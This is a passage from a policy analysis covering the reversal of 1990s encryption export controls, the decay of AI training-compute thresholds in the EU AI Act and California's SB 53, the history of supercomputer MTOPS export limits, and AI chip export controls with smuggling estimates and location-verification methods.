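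The *New York Times* put the discovery on its front page in June 1994. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), an account from an organisation that campaigns for strong encryption, calls the discovery the death blow for the chip. But the administration kept pursuing escrow in other forms for more than three years. Blaze thinks the policy would have failed anyway. A central store of keys would have attracted thieves, and Clipper needed special hardware when software could encrypt data for almost nothing.

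The National Research Council's report, published in May 1996, recommended that no law should bar any form of encryption within the United States, and that the government should progressively relax export controls without abolishing them. The report carried authority in large part because thirteen of the sixteen committee members had security clearances, and they concluded that the secret evidence was not essential to the argument. This made it much harder for officials to claim that critics would change their minds if they knew what the NSA knew.

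The controls were also being challenged in court. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student, sued in 1995 for the right to publish it without a licence. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel held that source code was speech and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional restraint on it. When the administration moved commercial encryption from the munitions rules to the Commerce Department's, she ruled against the Commerce rules too. A federal appeals court agreed with her in May 1999 by two votes to one, but later withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The new export rule came out before the rehearing.

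Another judge took the opposite view in the case of Phil Karn, an engineer who had asked to export a book that contained encryption code and a disk with the same code. The State Department allowed the book but not the disk, and in 1996 a court in Washington dismissed his challenge as a political question.

The public breaking of DES undercut the 1996 bargain. In July 1998 EFF's machine found a DES key in 56 hours. The following January it did so in 22 hours and 15 minutes, working with nearly 100,000 computers on the internet. (The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* conflates these two events.) The administration freed 56-bit exports two months after the first demonstration, which had shown that 56-bit keys offered little protection against a well-funded attacker. Industry soon pressed to export 128-bit encryption.

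Companies had argued all along that foreign customers would not buy products if the American government held a key to them. A 1998 study estimated that the policy would cost the economy between $35 billion and $96 billion by 2002. Such a wide range shows how speculative the estimate was, but foreign governments' decisions made the companies' argument credible. In 1997 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse key escrow, and the European Commission rejected it.

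Jarvis and Martin interviewed eleven people who had taken part in the dispute, and concluded that industry's fear of losing foreign markets did most to end key escrow. Bruce McConnell, who helped lead the White House's work on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". He also recalled that briefings for the president never mentioned the court cases as material to the policy. Richard George, a former NSA official, thought the court rulings were the main cause. Baker credited the combination of industry and privacy groups, though he noted that "nobody looked too closely" at industry's claim that products with key escrow could never sell abroad. He thought each country could perhaps have held the keys for its own users.

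Eleven interviews conducted more than twenty years later are weak evidence for ranking causes, and several of the interviewees had reason to flatter their own side. But the finding fits the earlier record well. Officials ignored public opposition, technical criticism and an unfavourable ruling for years, then changed policy when companies and allied governments would not cooperate. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, also reasoned that if foreigners were going to buy encryption anyway, it was better for them to buy an American product that the government understood. That argument made sense even to the intelligence agencies.

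The interviews cover the end of key escrow, but the 1999 export decision may have had different causes. By then more than 250 members of the House, well over half, had sponsored a new version of the SAFE Act. The appeals court had ruled for Bernstein four months before the White House's announcement. Congress might not have passed the bill, since two of the five committees that considered it had again made it stricter, but the administration risked losing control of the policy to Congress or the courts. Industry pressure probably explains why the government gave way, while Congress and the courts help explain why it went so far in 1999.

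The episode clearly fails the reversal test for a ratchet, because the administration removed the limits without a vote. Congress did not write the new policy into law, so a later president could have tightened the rules in the same way. The first opportunity came with the attacks of September 11, 2001. Days later, Senator Judd Gregg called for a law to guarantee government access to encrypted messages, but he dropped the idea within weeks. That autumn, Congress passed a law requiring the customer checks that banks had resisted for years.

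Encryption controls differed from financial rules in ways that help explain their reversal. Large software companies expected export controls to cost them foreign sales, and they had the money to fight. Banks could pass much of the cost of compliance to their customers, and the honest customers they turned away had little influence. Failures of encryption controls were also easier to see, because EFF could publish the time it took to break a key, whereas nobody can measure how much money criminals launder. Courts were a more serious threat to the encryption rules, since Bernstein could argue that the rules restricted speech. The challenge to the Bank Secrecy Act had failed, and FATF's recommendations are not law that a court could strike down. By 2000, 128-bit software had also fallen below the controllability floor, meaning it was too widely available for export controls to withhold.

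### Weak code that outlived the rule

The software that companies had written to comply with the limits remained after the limits were removed. When a browser opens a secure connection, it and the website must agree on a secret key over a connection that others can read. They do this with a different kind of key, which an attacker can break by solving a mathematical problem, such as finding the factors of a very large number. The old rules limited these keys to 512 bits in export software. An international team needed months to factor a number of that size in 1999, but by 2015 the task took hours.

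In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker on the same network as the victim, such as a café's Wi-Fi, could alter the browser's opening message so that it requested export-grade encryption from the website. Many websites still supported it and would send back a 512-bit key. Browsers on Apple and Android devices had a bug that made them accept this key even though they had not requested it. The attacker could then factor the key and read passwords and other private data. The flaw affected hundreds of thousands of websites, and perhaps millions.

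Two months later, researchers described a similar attack, Logjam. It targeted a different method of agreeing on keys and exploited a weakness in the connection protocol, so it could work even against a browser without bugs.

Kehl and colleagues call both flaws a direct result of the decision to split encryption into domestic and export grades. The weak keys certainly came from that decision, but programmers and website owners kept the old code for fifteen years after they last needed it, and the FREAK attack also relied on an unrelated mistake in the browsers. No one knows how often criminals or spies used either flaw before researchers found it.

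### How the pressure returned

Marc Rotenberg, who led EPIC through much of the dispute, told Jarvis and Martin that key escrow was a battle that "doesn't necessarily stay won". Governments have since looked for other ways to access encrypted data.

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 required American telephone companies to design their networks so that the police could tap them. Privacy groups won an important limit, so companies need not decrypt messages that customers have encrypted themselves. In 2005 regulators extended the duty to broadband providers and some internet telephone services, but the limit on decryption remained. In 2024 American officials discovered that Chinese hackers had broken into several phone companies and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. Critics of key escrow had warned of this kind of risk.

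In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents describing another approach, a secret programme to weaken commercial encryption and influence international standards. One document dated the effort to about the time the export rules ended. Jarvis and Martin suggest that the government may have invested more in covert methods because it had lost the public argument. The timing fits, though the documents don't give that reason. If Jarvis and Martin are right, governments that are blocked from using one method can switch to another, just as evaders can.

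For a while, the police seemed to manage without new powers. Blaze points out that in 2010 investigators met encryption in only six of 3,194 American wiretaps, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. But wiretaps capture conversations as they happen, not data stored on phones, which Apple and Google began to encrypt by default in 2014. In 2016 the FBI asked a court to make Apple help unlock a dead terrorist's phone, then withdrew the request when someone else found a way in. A Congressional Research Service (2016) report set out options for legislation, but Congress did not require companies to provide access.

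The FBI then damaged its own case by overstating how many phones encryption had locked it out of. It had told Congress and the public that the number was nearly 7,800 in one year, but in 2018 it admitted that it had counted many phones more than once. The true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. That is still a substantial problem for investigators, but the error made the FBI's other claims about encryption easier to dismiss.

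Britain has gone further. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows the government to order a company to maintain the ability to provide data, and the company may not reveal the order. In January 2025 the Home Office sent Apple such an order over an optional setting for iCloud, Apple's online storage service, that leaves only the user with the keys to most stored data. The *Washington Post* reported the order in February, and two weeks later Apple withdrew the setting from British users instead of building a way to access the data.

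The original order reportedly covered users worldwide, which brought American politicians into the dispute. In August the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. But in October the *Financial Times* reported that the Home Office had issued a new order limited to British users. Foreign pressure had apparently narrowed the demand but left it in place for people in Britain, who had no such ally.

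The European Union's dispute is about scanning messages. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services to search for images of child sexual abuse. Many services use end-to-end encryption, where only the sender and the recipient hold the keys, so the company cannot read the messages to search them. The phone would have to check each image against a database before encrypting it. Supporters argue that without this check, abusers will share such images safely. Opponents reply that it would put a search tool on every user's phone, and that a government could later add other material to the database, a form of function creep.

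The European Parliament adopted a position in 2023 that protected end-to-end encryption. Member governments argued for another two years before they dropped compulsory scanning from their own version in November 2025. They proposed instead to make permanent a temporary exemption from privacy law that lets companies voluntarily scan unencrypted messages. Their text would also require the Commission to review whether compulsory scanning had become necessary and feasible, so compulsory scanning could return even without a new failure.

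## Why fixed computing thresholds weaken every year

The 40-bit limit on exported encryption stayed the same while computers got faster, and within four years a student could break encryption of that strength. Several AI laws also use a fixed number, called a training-compute threshold, and impose legal duties when the amount of calculation used to train a model exceeds it.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above a threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the dangers and report serious incidents. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The EU amended the Act in 2026 and delayed the rules for many other systems, but it kept the original timetable for the duties on the largest models, according to the National Law Review.

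California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ training operations. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to developers above that threshold whose revenue exceeds $500 million a year. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same threshold until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Why lawmakers count operations

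Nobody can inspect a model's dangers before it exists, but a developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will take before starting it. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains why the amount of computation seemed a good guide to those dangers. Most of it went into pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. For several years, bigger pre-training runs reliably produced more capable models, and companies could roughly forecast a model's performance from the computation and data they used. Big runs also need scarce chips and a lot of electricity, so regulators could watch a few rich companies and leave everyone else alone.

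Compute has always been a proxy for danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that no research shows models becoming especially dangerous at 10²⁶ operations. Supporters of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, mostly defended the number as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept proxies in general, since the law often uses them, but object to this one because it tracks danger less and less well.

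### How long a threshold holds

Suppose that a dangerous capability, such as expert help with a biological weapon, needs a training run of C operations today. Developers keep finding more efficient methods, so each year the same result takes g times less calculation. After t years the capability needs

C / gᵗ

operations. It drops below a threshold T after

t = ln(C / T) / ln(g)

years. With C = 10²⁶, T = 10²⁵ and g = 3, the answer is 2.303 / 1.099, or about 2.1 years. After that, a developer can build the dangerous model without triggering the law. Five years from now the same capability would need 10²⁶ / 243 operations, so a threshold that still caught it would have to be near 4 × 10²³.

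The result depends heavily on g. The best-known estimate comes from Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in computing. Its researchers calculated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. An eight-month halving time makes g about 2.8.

| Compute needed halves every | g | Years until a 10²⁵ threshold misses the capability | Threshold needed after five years |
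|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 | 3.9 | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| 8 months | 2.8 | 2.2 | 5.5 × 10²³ |
| 5 months | 5.3 | 1.4 | 2.4 × 10²² |

Epoch AI measured how well models predict text, and the computing needed for a dangerous skill may fall at a different rate. The estimate also stops before the reasoning models that arrived in late 2024, so the current rate could well be higher. But even at the slowest rate in the table, the computing needed falls below the threshold in less than four years. Starting with a lower threshold doesn't help much, since at g = 3 each tenfold cut delays this by 2.1 years.

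While old capabilities take less and less compute to reach, more and more models pass the threshold, because companies keep spending more on training and each operation keeps getting cheaper. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act*, reported that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ operations within months. Inflation similarly brought more transactions under the American cash-reporting rule. The compute threshold has a worse problem, because as it covers more ordinary models it also covers fewer of the ways to build a given dangerous one.

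### Compute that the threshold misses

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. It beat other leading models at mathematics and coding, and OpenAI had not built it simply by making the pre-training run much larger. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a far smaller model that still outperformed many leading models in both subjects. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini. A few months later o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in mathematics and coding, and it too had probably used fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

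Post-training and run-time compute have both weakened fixed thresholds. Post-training is further training after pre-training, for example by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. It once took about 1 percent of the training budget, and by mid-2025 industry observers put it at 10 to 20 percent. SB 53 counts post-training compute. Run-time compute, the calculation a model does each time somebody uses it, is much harder to fit into a law about training. Caputo thinks lawyers would have to stretch the Act's phrase "cumulative compute" a long way to include it.

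Run-time compute shortens the life of a threshold. If longer thinking can replace a factor r of training compute, the capability needs only C / r operations in training, and the formula becomes

t = (ln(C / T) − ln(r)) / ln(g)

If r is 3 in the earlier example, the capability falls below the threshold after 1.1 years instead of 2.1. If r is 10, it starts below the threshold. Both values of r are invented, and the trade is limited in practice because somebody has to pay for the extra computation every time. A well-funded group attacking one target could afford that more easily than a casual user.

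Even counting training compute is hard. Training runs often crash and restart from a saved point, and it isn't obvious whether the repeated work counts. Companies use one model to generate training data for another, and a regulator has to decide which model's total should include that compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a company that uses a regulated model to discover a more efficient design, then trains a new model on that design with too little compute to trigger the law. These questions have workable answers, but states may choose different ones, and a company near the threshold has a reason to prefer whichever keeps it below.

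### Lower it, hold it, raise it or replace it

The case for lowering the threshold is that a model that can help someone make a pathogen will be as dangerous in five years as it is now, even if it costs less to train. But a much lower threshold would bring in many more developers. Suppose a rented chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and costs $2.50 an hour. A run of 10²⁶ operations would then cost about $170 million, which few organisations can afford, while a run of 4 × 10²³ would cost about $700,000, which a university department or small company could afford. Most of these developers would be building harmless models. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations in 2020, and it could barely hold a conversation. The European Commission's guidelines already treat 10²³ as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, so a systemic-risk threshold of 4 × 10²³ would cover a large share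 of the models the Act calls general-purpose.

A government could instead keep the threshold fixed and accept that increasingly capable models will fall below it. This makes some sense because the biggest training runs usually reach a new capability first. Officials would learn of the capability while only a few companies had it, and would have a couple of years to patch software or improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. This works only if somebody uses that time, and it leaves developers who reach the capability later with less computing, perhaps more careless ones, with no duties at all.

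In Europe, the political pressure has been to raise the threshold. France and Germany wanted this to ease the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way to rebut the presumption of risk. Raising the threshold makes sense for a law meant to cover whichever models are currently the most powerful, since regulators have few technical staff and could waste their time on tens of middling models. But it would defeat the purpose of a law meant to catch a particular danger. In the worked example, a threshold of 10²⁶ would begin to miss the capability immediately.

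The Commission can change the threshold by itself through a delegated act, and the AI Act requires it to keep the criteria up to date. It planned to brief member states in September 2025, but by April 2026 it had not committed to any change, so this control has not become stricter so far.

The remaining option is a different trigger, and the AI Act already has one. The Commission can designate a model based on its capabilities, whatever its training compute. A capability test directly measures what lawmakers care about, but it can't be run until the model is built, and researchers disagree about how to measure properties such as a tendency to deceive. Caputo adds that officials can't test every model, so they need a quick way to decide which ones to examine, and in practice they will probably use the compute threshold.

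Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate companies whose annual spending on AI research or computing passes a set amount. Only five to ten American firms build the most powerful systems, and a spending test would cover them whether their next advance came from pre-training, post-training or a method not yet invented. Regulators could also examine dangers that don't belong to any one model, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems. American law has long treated banks and insurers similarly, because their products change too fast for rules about each one.

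This would cover fewer firms than a falling compute threshold but examine each more closely. It could miss a small company that builds something dangerous cheaply, which rising efficiency makes easier. Lawmakers could use both tests and cover any developer that meets either one. SB 53 instead applies its heaviest duties only to developers that pass 10²⁶ operations and also earn more than $500 million. A company that never trains a model above 10²⁶ operations is outside the law, however much it earns.

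### The supercomputer limits that kept rising

The United States has tried to set numerical limits on computing power before. In the 1980s it agreed with Japan, the other main producer, to control exports of the ten or so fastest computers, which the two governments listed by name. From 1991 they set the limit in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The table shows the level above which an export needed a licence, based on *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). The figures from 1996 onwards are for civilian buyers in higher-risk countries such as China and Russia.

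| Year announced | Licence limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 |
| 2000 | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

On average the limit doubled every year. Officials had little choice but to raise it, because office servers soon matched the fast machines of a few years earlier. By 2004 an ordinary new desktop ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so the 1992 limit would have required export licenses for almost every computer. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed supercomputer limits obsolete and suggested indexing them to the state of the technology.

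Export limits on supercomputers had to rise because computing got cheaper and the machines spread, and a widely owned machine is not worth controlling. AI rules use compute as a sign of what a model can do. The same number of operations produces a more capable model each year, so an AI threshold has to fall to keep covering models of the same capability. Chip export controls are closer to the supercomputer rules because they also limit hardware by its performance.

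### The controllability floor

In 1995 the US government commissioned a study to find out where the supercomputer limit should be. In *Building on the Basics*, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) proposed both a limit and a method for setting it. They first looked for the most powerful computer that governments could no longer keep from spreading, either because manufacturers sold too many of them through too many dealers or because buyers could easily upgrade a smaller computer to the same level. If the countries of concern had a more powerful computer of their own, they used that one instead. They called this level of performance the controllability floor. They then looked for the least demanding military task that still needed a computer above the floor, because a control makes sense only while such a task exists.

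In mid-1995 they put the floor at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of military research tasks began at about 7,000 and a group of battlefield tasks at about 10,000, so there was still room for a limit. But they expected the floor to reach 7,500 by 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before 2000. They also noted that better algorithms lower the computing power a task needs, so the gap closes from both sides. If the task gets g times easier each year and the floor rises h-fold, a task that needs A today meets a floor of F after

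t = ln(A / F) / ln(g × h)

years. Goodman and colleagues' forecast implies that the floor would rise by about a third each year. Even with no improvement in algorithms, it would have reached the 10,000 group in less than three years.

The same formula applies to AI training. Suppose, with invented figures, that anyone can rent enough chips unnoticed for a training run of 10²³ operations, and that a dangerous capability needs 10²⁶. If g is 3 and the amount that people can rent unnoticed grows by 40 percent a year, the gap closes in 4.8 years. After that, any threshold low enough to catch the capability would be too low to enforce.

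Setting the floor takes judgement, and the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, criticised the study's choice. Its report *Export Controls* (1998) found no empirical evidence in the study that machines at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. The study had not worked out what controlling them would cost, and it was vague about how many units made a computer too common to track, giving figures from 200 to several thousand. GAO also found that countries such as China could not readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers that had no restrictions. The criticism of the evidence is fair, and it suggests that officials may have given up some control a little early. It barely weakens the forecast, though, given what an ordinary desktop could do by 2004. A 1998 follow-up to the study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, concluded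 that the controls were still viable "although much weaker than in the past".

The government raised the limits in January 1996, and the number of computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in 1997. Exporters now had to decide for themselves whether a buyer was civilian or military. An IBM subsidiary sent 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory without licences, and later pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine. A Chinese military institute obtained another machine through a dealer in Hong Kong.

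Congress responded in November 1997, while the floor was still rising, by requiring exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a higher-risk country. Officials had to check on the machine after delivery. A president who wanted to raise the notification level had to justify the change to Congress and wait six months. These rules meet the cause and growth tests for a ratchet.

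The computer export controls also come close to meeting the reversal test. Presidents kept raising the thresholds but couldn't remove the procedure. In January 2001 President Clinton said he supported ending the controls because they lacked a meaningful standard, but he kept them because the 1997 law required it. Around that time, three expert reviews recommended dropping MTOPS as the measure of performance, partly because buyers could link many cheap computers into a powerful one. In 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the law. In 2006 officials changed the unit of measurement to weighted teraflops (Federal Register, *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*, 2006).

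In 2023 the Commerce Department raised the limit again, from 29 weighted teraflops to 70, because ordinary database servers were about to exceed it. It expected the new limit to last a few years and predicted no change in the number of licence applications (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023)). The 1997 law still required the department to send Congress a report and wait 60 days before the change took effect.

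## AI chip export controls, from sales bans to location tracking

By the time the Commerce Department raised its supercomputer limit in 2023, it was also restricting exports of the chips that companies use to train AI. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these graphics processing units (GPUs), and factories in Taiwan make them. These rules also set a performance limit, which the government has since both raised and lowered. Officials, members of Congress and Nvidia have also been developing controls that track chips after they are sold, and these have mostly expanded.

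### How the sales limits moved

*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, traces the early steps. The table continues the sequence to November 2026.

| Date | What the government did | Gap it wanted to close |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China | Earlier rules covered chipmaking machines and named firms such as Huawei, but not AI chips in general |
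| October 2023 | Changed the performance test and covered more countries | Nvidia had redesigned its chips to pass the first test |
| December 2024 | Blacklisted many more Chinese firms and controlled more chipmaking tools | China could build its own chips |
| January 2025 | Published the "diffusion" rule, which limited sales to most of the world | Chinese firms could get chips through other countries |
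| April 2025 | Required a licence for Nvidia's H20 | Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 test |
| May 2025 | Withdrew the diffusion rule | Loosening |
| July 2025 | Allowed H20 sales again | Loosening |
| January 2026 | Allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X | Loosening |
| November 2026 | Required a licence to rent large amounts of computing power abroad to Chinese firms | Chinese firms could rent chips that they couldn't buy |

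The 2022 rule restricted chips based on how fast they could calculate and how fast they could pass data to other chips. Nvidia slowed down the links and sold China the A800 and H800, which were otherwise close to its best products. A year later the department stopped counting link speed, which brought both chips under the ban. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculates far more slowly but has fast memory, so it is good at running already trained models. Chinese companies imported almost $18 billion worth before the department restricted that chip too, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). These sales were legal, and the sequence followed Kane's regulatory dialectic, with one company doing most of the avoiding.

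The diffusion rule, which President Biden's officials published a week before they left office, was by far the broadest step. It let about 18 close allies buy chips freely, shut out China and a few other countries, and capped purchases by most of the rest of the world. CSIS (2025), a Washington think tank, observed that some countries in the capped group might try to join the favoured one, drift towards China or form a bloc of their own. The Trump administration withdrew the rule two days before companies had to comply, so these possibilities were never tested.

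The H20 restriction lasted about three months, during which smugglers brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China, the *Financial Times* reported. Epoch AI thinks that lifting the restriction reduced black-market demand at first, though China then limited H20 imports itself. A stricter sales limit can therefore increase smuggling, because it sends legal buyers to smugglers.

The department began to license the H200 and MI325X case by case when they were one generation behind the best chips. Its conditions included checks on customers and outside testing of the chips. Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, about as much computing power as OpenAI had, according to the think tank IFP. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 of them were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale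 imports. So Beijing's import approvals, as well as American rules, now limit what China buys. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, judged that the sales would help Chinese AI firms in the short term without altering China's drive to make its own chips.

Tang and Tran also described cloud rental as the easiest route for Chinese firms. Until November 2026 a Chinese company could generally rent a chip it was barred from buying, for example in a Malaysian data centre, without anyone breaking American rules. In June Representatives John Moolenaar and Josh Gottheimer proposed know-your-customer checks at American cloud companies, and Gottheimer complained of adversaries "simply renting what they can't buy" (Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026)).

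The Commerce Department acted first and more broadly. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the department's rule of 16 November covers overseas data centres that supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies with headquarters in China. An H100, a leading Nvidia chip of 2022, scores about 15,800 points, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s, which is plenty for a university department but far too few to train a leading model. If the limit applies to each data centre separately, as the wording suggests, a Chinese company could avoid it by renting a little from each of several data centres, much as money launderers split their deposits to stay under $10,000.

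### How many chips get through

Customs records don't include smuggled chips, so Epoch AI estimated their number in two ways, one from the selling end of the trade and one from the buying end. The first estimate started with every allegation of chip diversion from 2024 and 2025 that Epoch AI collected from indictments and press investigations. It discounted the total for claims that might be false, then scaled it up for undiscovered cases. The second estimate multiplied the number of Chinese dealers in 2024 (between 38 and 150) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (between about 200 and 12,000), then adjusted for buyers who didn't use dealers.

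A computer drew thousands of random values from the plausible range for each uncertain number and recorded the results. Averaging the two methods gave a central estimate of 466,000 chips over the two years, with a 90 percent range from 211,000 to 1.09 million. Many of the chips were newer and faster than the H100, so Epoch AI estimates that their combined computing power equaled that of 660,000 H100s, or roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

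The discovery rate matters most in the first method. Suppose, with an invented figure, that chips worth 150,000 H100s really did reach China in the cases already known. Then the total is

known chips / share of smuggling discovered

which gives 187,500 if investigators and journalists have found 80 percent of the trade, 600,000 if they have found 25 percent and 1.5 million if they have found 10 percent. Epoch AI used 25 percent as its central value, partly because studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud suggest rates of 25 and 33 percent. That is a reasonable guess, but chip smuggling could easily be harder or easier to discover than tax evasion.

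The two methods gave fairly similar answers, 530,000 H100s from the selling end and 700,000 from the buying end. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since both depend on some of the same press reports. The dealer method also relies heavily on an earlier estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone. But even the low end of the range is more than 200,000 chips. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from CNAS, the think tank behind that earlier estimate, gives another reason to expect a large trade, reporting that only two of 22 notable models that Chinese developers had built entirely in China by 2025 had been trained on Chinese chips.

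Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the computing power in the allegations, and no court has ruled on either:

- American prosecutors charged several employees of Supermicro, which builds servers, with sending $2.5 billion worth to a front company that passed many of them on to China. The indictment specifically says that $510 million worth arrived in April and May 2025.
- Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at its sites. The Justice Department is investigating. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators that the company had found no proof of smuggling (The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026)).

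The other cases are much smaller. In a plea deal, the company Hao Global accepted responsibility for a scheme in which 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China. Another case involved 400 older A100s. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and trade data to trace other routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

Chip smuggling is easier to study than money laundering. Nvidia knows how many chips it has sold, and each chip is a physical object with a location. If officials could check those locations, they would have a measure of the controls' success, which anti-money-laundering rules have never had. They would also have far more information about legitimate buyers.

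### Finding a chip after the sale

The simplest way to check where chips are is to have the company sign a statement, called an attestation, that they are where the licence says. This costs almost nothing and deters honest firms from being careless, but smugglers will sign false statements.

Inspectors can visit a site and check a random sample of its chips. Suppose a site should hold 10,000 chips and a tenth are missing. If an inspector picks 30 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips, the chance of finding at least one missing is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 percent. If only one chip in a hundred is missing, the chance drops to 26 percent. Inspectors also see only what is there that day, and an owner who knows the date can borrow chips to fill the gaps. Boxed servers are another difficulty. Huang testified that buyers often leave servers boxed for weeks or months, and that at some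 point Nvidia got the impression that Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed.

Signal timing works from a distance. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so

greatest possible distance = 100 kilometres × round-trip time in milliseconds

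If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in four milliseconds, the chip is within 400 kilometres. A chip on the Chinese island of Hainan, almost 2,000 kilometres away, would need about 20 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster than light, so a chip can appear further away than it is but never nearer. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early case for the method, conceded that it is much less precise than satellite positioning but argued that it is harder to fake. Satellite signals also reach data centres poorly, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains.

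CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that timing a chip's replies can locate it to within about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That corresponds to a timing error of a third of a millisecond and is precise enough to tell Malaysia from China. A slow reply is harder to interpret, because it could come from a smuggled chip or a congested network. A chip that is switched off or still in its box sends no reply.

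The secret key is the weak point, because someone who extracts it from a chip could use a small computer in Malaysia to respond to location checks for a GPU that is now in Shenzhen. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes identifying each GPU by tiny physical quirks instead. In small tests the method picked out the right GPU up to 100 percent of the time, but nobody knows how it would perform across millions of chips or against someone trying to defeat it.

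| Method | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Company attestation | What the owner is willing to sign | Whether the statement is true |
| On-site inspection | Which chips are present that day | Anything that happens between visits |
| Signal timing | That the chip, or at least its key, is within a certain distance | Who is using the chip; chips that are off or boxed |

None of these methods shows who is using the computing power, unless an inspector also checks customer records. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes this objection with the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might be running an American company's regional service or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. It also argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale. The objection about users is stronger, and it explains why the government needed a separate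 rule for renting.

In an October 2026 CSET study, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and several ways of locating a chip electronically. Only physical inspection and signal timing met all four of their criteria, which were that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The researchers then simulated more than ten million scenarios with different costs and smuggling rates. In every one, signal timing caught at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspection. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Feldgoise about the study.

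That result is large partly because an automatic message costs much less than a plane ticket. The researchers still recommend inspections as a follow-up, and they say timing has serious limitations. They expect tracking to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but Feldgoise called the amount of smuggling it would deter "unknowable". Feldgoise also said that enforcement could never stop all smuggling and should aim to break up the big rings. By that standard, a modest amount of smuggling is normal and doesn't mean the controls have failed.

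### The Chip Security Act

In August 2025 Reuters reported that American authorities had already secretly put location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips that they thought smugglers might divert (Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control*, 2025). That tactic depends on suspicion of a particular shipment, whereas the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would apply to every advanced AI chip that leaves the country. The original bill called for "chip security mechanisms" before export and required companies to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering (CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*).

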